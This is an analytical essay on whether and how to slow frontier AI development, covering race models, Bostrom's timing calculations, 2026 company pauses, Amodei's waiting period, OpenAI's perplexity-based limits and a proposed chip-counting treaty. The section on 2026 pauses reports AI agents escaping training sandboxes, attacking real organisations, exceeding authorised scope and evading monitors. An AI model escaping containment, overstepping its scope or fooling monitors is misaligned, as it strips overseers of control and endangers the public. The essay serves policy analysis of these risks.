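Whether slowing is worthwhile depends on how much safer one developer is than the other. If the rival would also adopt the new safeguards, the limit for a two-year delay rises from 15% to 22%. If the rival's system is no more dangerous than the careful developer's, a delay cannot increase the risk. Miotti disagrees on this point with people who want democracies to win the race. He believes superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, so he doesn't think having the more careful side build it would make anyone safe.

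The effect of slowing also depends on the length of the careful developer's lead. If the rival is a year behind, an 11-month delay lowers the risk from 20% to about 18%, but a 13-month delay lets the rival finish first and raises the risk to 40%. A company that slows alone therefore has to keep its delay shorter than its lead, which is hard to estimate because rivals keep their best models secret.

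Companies treat slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI this way and notes that both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back for a week risks losing customers, investors and researchers. She adds that OpenAI changed its safety requirements in 2025 to let it relax them if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

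*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build AI in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the first to finish wins. The danger can increase with more teams, more hostility between them and, more surprisingly, better information about how capable each team is. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners, whereas one that doesn't know where it stands might be more cautious. Outside evaluators could therefore make a race more dangerous by revealing who is ahead, though they could also make it safer by confirming that every company is following the same safety rules.

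Better safety methods do not necessarily slow a race either. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that selfish developers would accept more risk than is rational for humanity. If a new method halved the risk, such a developer might launch sooner, which would undo some of the benefit.

Agreements between American companies would not cover China, the rival mentioned most often. In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%, according to a United Nations panel cited in The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies must keep their lead. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, as The Decoder reports in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as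 a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

Chinese models remain close to the best American ones despite America's large lead in chips. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, attributes this partly to chip smuggling and the use of American computing power through foreign data centres. Whatever the reasons, the small gap means that a long American slowdown would need either China's agreement or much tighter control of chips.

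Amodei wants coordination first between companies in democratic countries and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. Miotti would begin with agreements between pairs of countries, backed by deterrence and by Western control over advanced chips. Both plans are meant to keep q low. Bostrom warns that an agreement could raise q if some countries cheat in secret, or if an exemption for national security moves the work into military programmes with less outside scrutiny.

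### Computing power that builds up during a pause

A pause in training new models can delay AI progress by less than the length of the pause, because chip factories keep running and people keep inventing better algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can use all the accumulated chips and algorithms. Bostrom thinks the resulting jump could be riskier than steady progress, partly because society would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between.

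Suppose the computing power available for the largest training runs triples every year, and governments stop those runs for two years. Afterwards a developer could train with nine times as much as before. If that lets it return to the old trend within a year, a superintelligence due in year five would still arrive on time, but one due in year one would arrive at least a year late. The objection is therefore stronger against a pause long before the dangerous systems are due than against one just before them.

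Pacing partly avoids a rapid catch-up after a pause because developers keep building stronger models at a limited rate. Governments could also end a pause in steps, for example by letting the size of training runs double every six months. A pause would leave some chips unbuilt, since companies buy them expecting to use them, and running existing models for customers would use many of the rest. Catching up can cancel the time a pause gained, but it will not usually bring superintelligence earlier than if nobody had paused.

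The problem is harder for a ban that lasts for decades. If algorithms and ordinary computers keep improving, people may eventually be able to build dangerous systems without large numbers of special chips. Miotti's proposed method for verifying his ban would then stop working.

### What people lose by waiting

Rodriguez points out that people could go on using today's models during a slowdown, and that businesses and scientists have barely begun to exploit them. But this does not answer Bostrom, because the benefits he has in mind come from superintelligence itself.

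About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without it. If it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance x of it killing everyone satisfied

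(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% is the break-even point between launching now and never launching. It does not make a 90% risk acceptable, because people may be able to wait until the risk is lower. Bostrom also calculates how long they should wait. He finds that they should usually launch at once if the risk starts low, and otherwise should seldom wait more than a few years. Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little when progress is slow and soon achieves enough when it is fast. In his basic model, never launching is best only when the initial risk is extremely high and safety work makes almost no progress.

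Combining Bostrom's basic assumptions with the delay model gives a simple rule. People maximise their life expectancy by launching once the risk has fallen to

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + h),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ is the rate after a successful one. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match the 40 years people have left. With h at 0.1, P* is about 19%, so if the risk started at 20%, people should wait less than four months.

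But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Death rates rise with age, so a constant 2.5% rate gives more than three times the actual number of deaths in the first years of a delay. Using 0.75% changes the answer from months to about a decade. The last row of the table applies the same formula to humanity's survival alone, with an invented 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from everything else.

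| What the decision counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% of people die | 19% | 3 to 4 months |
| Life expectancy, with today's death rate | 0.75% of people die | 6% | 11 years (somewhat less as the population ages) |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% risk of extinction | 1% | 30 years |

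The moral question in the last row makes a large difference. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people who already exist. He explains in his introduction to a forum version that he had also planned to analyse existential risk from an impersonal standpoint, but left that out because of the paper's length. If the lives of future generations also count, extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and a long delay is easier to justify.

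A critic quoted in the discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* complains that the calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem and that people will use it to promote acceleration anyway. The reply is that concern for existing people is one part of a more complicated view and is worth analysing separately. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That is a fair criticism of how readers may use the paper, but the paper itself warns that its results are not policy recommendations.

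Bostrom's results also depend on people's preferences and circumstances. Discounting future years usually lengthens the best delay, while a much better life after launch shortens it. The best launch date is generally earlier for people who are old, ill or poor than for people who are young and comfortable.

In a 2024 paper that Bostrom summarises, the economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice. He asked how long a society should run an AI system that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. The answer depended heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to their well-being, they should run the system for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction.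 If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, at a risk of about 4%. Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates, the same consideration that drives Bostrom's results.

People who reject both slowing and prohibition often think the risk is too small to justify either. We can test this by counting only deaths. About 124 million people die every two years at the present rate, and a two-year delay would let all of them die if superintelligence would otherwise have prevented every death. With h at 0.1, the delay prevents failure in 18% of the cases that would otherwise fail. If the starting risk is 20%, that saves about 300 million of the people now alive, on average. If it is 0.12%, the estimate given by the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the delay saves fewer than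 two million. The lives saved equal the lives lost at a starting risk of about 8%, or 4% if superintelligence would prevent only half of the deaths. Many AI researchers give estimates close to those figures, so reasonable people can disagree about a two-year delay even if they agree on the rate of safety progress.

Fist and colleagues are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and they worry that governments would regulate badly. They favour preparing now and slowing down only if automated research crosses a danger threshold. Little would be lost under this plan if the sceptics are right. But it requires someone to recognise the threshold before research passes it, and to have the power to make every leading company respond.

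## What pauses have achieved, and what limits are proposed

Nobody has the power to make every leading AI company slow down. The slowdowns so far have been voluntary, and the companies have decided how long to stop and how much to disclose about the results.

The best-known attempt to pause all AI laboratories at once failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted companies to spend that time writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No laboratory stopped, and no government intervened. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company that July. OpenAI made no promise to wait, though it could probably have complied with little disruption,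 since its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that it was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work, mostly after their own agents got past safeguards. The table combines the companies' accounts with press reports.

| What stopped | Reason | Length | Use of the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some reinforcement learning at OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest planned run | Stronger isolation and network controls | Another escape in September |
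| Higher-risk training environments at Anthropic, summer | Its models' attacks on real organisations | Several weeks | Security and alignment work | Effect unclear |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, September | An agent's escape from a training sandbox | Unclear | Safety and security work | Effect unclear |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved | Unclear | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
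| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, due in November | Precaution, with no incident behind it according to Amodei | At least six weeks, until January | Protecting the weights and improving alignment | Too early to tell |

About a month after the August pause, an agent got out of a training sandbox, so two weeks of work on isolation had not made it reliable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, gives this escape as the cause of the September pause. OpenAI reportedly noticed it within minutes, but outsiders can't tell whether the August pause contributed to that. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they don't say how long it lasted or what it achieved.

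Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept one unreliable model away from the public, but a successor soon followed. By 17 November, Willison (2026) was writing about GPT-6.2 Astra, which in some tests evaded monitors better than GPT-6 Astra did.

Anthropic has disclosed more about what it did with its delay. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and it is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also reviewing its training environments and pretraining data to improve alignment. The closest thing to a result is that the company fixed more than 18,000 security issues, but those fixes don't show whether alignment improved.

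The delay was also narrower than a pause, because small-scale research continued. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones, but it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 only weeks earlier. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day, according to a CNBC report cited in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, though the essay also contained other business news.

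Rivals kept going. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when Anthropic had already put off its own training run.

A company could show much more by asking an outside body to run the same test before and after a pause. The UK AI Security Institute's August tests found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. If a pause halved the true rate, testers would need more than 500 runs before the pause and more than 500 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A company that can run a thousand agents at once could do this with little difficulty.

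### Promises to pause

Companies have also promised to stop if certain dangers appear. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, promising to hold back more capable systems until it had stronger safeguards. The company defined numbered safety levels and committed to defining level 4 by the time a model reached level 3.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without first publishing the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for level 4. The company had applied level 3 protections because the model might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated, that it had disclosed the change in a later revision, and that it had at least set capability thresholds for level 4. Even if all of this is true, the original promise did not bind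 the company.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This condition is defensible because pausing could let a less careful rival finish first, but if the leading American companies are only a few months apart, such a lead will seldom last long.

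Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market filing that its call to pace frontier AI development "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Within weeks, the company announced that it had delayed pretraining anyway. Its written commitments have therefore been a poor guide to its behaviour in both directions, which makes it harder for rivals to decide whether to slow down too.

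### Why one moratorium held and a treaty did not

Biologists once paused some of their research successfully. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stronger containment for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines the next year, then relaxed them within a few years as the risks appeared smaller.

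Conditions were unusually favourable. The technique was about a year old, so few laboratories could use it, and most of those depended on public funders who could cut off their money. The letter also named particular kinds of experiment, so researchers knew what they were agreeing to. Biologists had little reason to cheat in secret, because they earned credit by publishing, which would have exposed the breach. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from using a model internally without telling anyone. Even in biology, compliance weakened when the stakes rose. In 1977, while several laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene, a team in San Francisco used a carrier molecule before the NIH had certified it.

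The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, is a much worse precedent. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty, then expanded the programme it had promised to give up. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug-maker and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but had little firm evidence until a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

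The convention provided for no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Weapons work was also easy to disguise, since the same equipment can produce anthrax or a vaccine.

According to Scientific American, when Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown earlier in 2026, it cited agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and said that laboratories would need a credible way to show they had slowed. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of these missiles in about four years, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's factories. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

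Large clusters of AI chips resemble missiles because they are expensive, come from very few manufacturers and are hard to hide. Research on better algorithms is more like work on germ weapons, because a small group can do it in an ordinary building and much of it looks the same as permitted work. A rule about a company's internal use of a model falls in between, because that use leaves records, but the company keeps them.

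### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. As Mynavi News sets them out:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model, began using it internally or released it. They would also have to publish serious incidents.
- A government agency, or a third party licensed by the government, would test and audit models. Authorities could block training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk to society.
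- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait.
- Authorities could block a model that reached a set level of ability without meeting safety and security standards to match.

The waiting period is the most original of these proposals. Amodei calls it a "control rod", after the rods that limit the speed of a nuclear reaction. It would directly affect the time between generations, which Ord identified as what determines whether growth can run away.

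We can estimate how tight the limit would be by assuming each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, training one takes at least 30 days, and a company uses every new model to develop its successor as soon as the law allows.

| Wait before a new model may help | Shortest time between generations | Maximum growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | About 4,600-fold |
| 14 days | 44 days | About 310-fold |
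| 60 days | 90 days | About 17-fold |
| 90 days | 120 days | About 8-fold |

A 60-to-90-day wait would prevent the extreme case, but progress could still be much faster than the fourfold growth that would come from one generation every six months. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, similarly objects that the plan would let the industry "get dangerously close to the line". Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day wait, which allows far more growth than the law Amodei wants. He says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

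The rule also has gaps. A company could keep using its previous model to improve its next one during the wait. If the law covered only large jumps in ability, the company could split a large jump into several small ones. Anthropic exempts security and safety research from its own waiting period, which is sensible because people need a good model for that work. But much of what makes a model easier to train safely also makes it easier to train in general, so an inspector would have to decide whether each task qualified for the exemption.

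Finding a breach would depend on records of which model did which work, and only someone inside the company could check them, so the embedded evaluators are essential to the waiting period. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have done well to let evaluators in, but that neither has given them the full access it promised, because companies also want to protect their trade secrets. He doubts that risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them, and points out that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy California law and another that it treats as its real policy.

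Another difficulty is whether the agency or the company should bear the burden of proof. If an agency may block a model only after showing that it poses an unacceptable risk, most models will go ahead, because nobody has a reliable test for such a risk. If the company must first show that its safeguards are adequate, a strict agency would have to refuse any system approaching superintelligence, because nobody can yet show this for such a system. Amodei's second principle seems closer to putting the burden on the agency, and his fifth closer to putting it on the company. The details of the law would therefore determine whether it was a formality or close to a ban.

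Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, think for this reason that regulating AI model by model cannot work. They warn that dangerous development would continue "with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams. Under Amodei's plan, a company that obeyed the new law could still be liable for harm it caused through lack of reasonable care, which partly answers this objection. But liability can't deter a catastrophe that leaves no one to sue, because lawsuits come after the harm.

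Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have supported was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. In the essay, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. To test this, Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

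The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties such as assessing risks, publishing safety plans or reporting serious incidents. According to Business Standard, none of them limits how quickly models can improve themselves.

### OpenAI's limits relative to people

Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A developer would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the test at the first threshold would be monitorability. This puts the burden of proof on the developer more clearly than Amodei's plan does. It is also a change for OpenAI, whose earlier statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, treated slowing the whole field as a question that research might help to answer.

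They favour basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is a flawed measure of intelligence relative to people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time. By this measure, AI passed people years ago, when it could do very little of their work. Perplexity can rank models against each other, but relating that ranking to human ability would require other evidence.

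In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki openly lists four weaknesses of the measure.

The scores are hard to compare between companies, which use different test texts and training data. Microsoft has shown that comparison is possible with some cooperation. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, using OpenAI's test set and the same way of dividing text into tokens. But the test set comes from OpenAI's internal code. An industry-wide standard would need text that no company had trained on, and someone trustworthy to keep it secret.

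Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results at a score of about 0.76, and nobody had predicted that score. A limit of 0.7 might therefore come well before the next dangerous ability or just after it.

The third weakness Pachocki identifies is the most serious for a safety limit. Perplexity measures pretraining and misses abilities that developers add later, such as reasoning at length. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A company that reached such a limit today could put its computing power into reinforcement learning instead.

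No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach. If the minimum is 0.6, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.3, the same fall removes only a fifth. Equal drops in log-perplexity may therefore reflect very different gains in ability.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. In an artificial example, a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 45% and one wrong token 55% has a log-perplexity of 0.80, though its best guess is never right. A second model gives the correct token 90% in seven cases out of ten and 5% in the rest. Its log-perplexity is worse, at 0.97, but its best guess is right 70% of the time.

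One advantage of the score is that an evaluator with access to a base model could verify it by running the model on secret text, without trusting the company's account. The evaluator would still have to know that the model existed. Monitorability, the proposed test for passing the first threshold, has no agreed measure, and evaluation awareness could distort any measure that developers chose.

OpenAI has left most of the practical questions open. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Reuters found similar gaps in Pachocki's proposal, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). In *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, Hindustan Times asks whether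 rivals, and developers who publish their models' weights, would accept a cap.

Even disclosure may face legal obstacles. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its scores too, but thinks American securities law may prevent this until at least 14 December because of the company's recent share sale.

### Bans and a treaty that counts chips

Some politicians want to prohibit superintelligence outright. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. To become law, it would need either the signature of President Trump, who opposes strict AI rules, or a two-thirds vote in both houses. The same month, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a private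 member's bill to prohibit developing superintelligence. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

Enforcing a ban would be harder than enacting one, because nobody can test whether a system surpasses people in nearly all intellectual work until the system exists, which is too late. Regulators would have to stop developers earlier, using a warning sign such as the size of a training run, how far AI had automated research, or perplexity. Each is an incomplete measure, so a ban would face the same measurement problems as Amodei's and OpenAI's plans. But it would put the burden of proof on developers, who could not go ahead merely because the evidence was unclear. The temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would be easier to enforce than its permanent ban, since inspectors could look for large training runs without judging how intelligent the result might be.

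Amodei calls both stopping and pausing infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't say whether he would want a pause that included every relevant country. If he would, his objection is about verification and diplomacy; otherwise, his case rests largely on his undefended belief that companies can build superintelligence safely.

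The most detailed plan for including every country is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI that was safe.

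A group that stayed below the size limit could not easily break the training limit, because sixteen H100s working at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 calculations. The training limit is about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training computation, and would put new models well behind those of 2023 unless algorithms improved.

Inspectors would verify the treaty by tracking chips from the factory and checking what they were used for. Governments would also use their own intelligence and could demand inspections of suspicious sites. Chips suit this approach better than anything else in AI, for the same reasons that missiles did in 1987. But the draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence with less computing power. That would be harder to verify because inspectors can't count ideas as they can chips, and a government could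 hide a few dozen researchers much more easily than the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat, its biological weapons program.

The plan would also need a response to cheating. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. MIRI would reply that superintelligence is more dangerous still, but this is persuasive only to people who roughly share its estimate of the risk.

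### Whether the rules protect the leading companies

Critics from the industry suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want rules that would keep out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only established laboratories could afford the lawyers, so they would write the rules and shut newcomers out of the market. He also says Amodei does not consider how to control the officials who would have the power to shut a model down.

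The charge is stronger against some proposals than others. Audits and licences have fixed costs, which are a heavier burden for a newcomer than for a company worth a trillion dollars. Amodei would limit his rules to developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, but a start-up that began to catch up would face all of the rules at once. His curbs on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, would also protect the companies whose models others copy.

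A waiting period or a common capability limit holds back the leader, which reaches the limit first and has to stop while others catch up. Anthropic would have to keep its best new model out of research for two or three months, and a follower could use that time to close the gap. A firm that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to propose such a rule, though this doesn't show that either company's motives are pure.

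Le Pogam's point about officials holds regardless of the companies' motives. An agency that could stop any training run would be a tempting target for political pressure, and its staff would probably have to come from the few people who understand frontier models, many of whom have worked for the companies. Published reasons for each decision and a right of appeal would help, but they would also slow the agency down when it most needed to act quickly.

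InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomes the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading companies signed in September, but argues that a single company going back on its word would be enough to endanger the public. He has direct experience of this problem, given what happened to Anthropic's own pledge in February.

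### The United States and China

American law could bind every company compared so far without covering China. Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei instead wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres, which he thinks would give American companies enough of a lead to be careful.

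This may be the most practical way to gain time without an agreement, but it makes an agreement harder to reach. China would have to accept limits on its AI from a country that was also trying to keep it behind, and might reasonably suspect that the limits served the same purpose. MIRI's proposed treaty would avoid that problem by restricting both sides, but it would require letting foreign inspectors into American data centres.

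After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a continuing dialogue on AI. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack, but it does not limit what either country builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in 1963. They did not sign their first treaty limiting nuclear arsenals until 1972, or agree to station inspectors at each other's missile factories until 1987.
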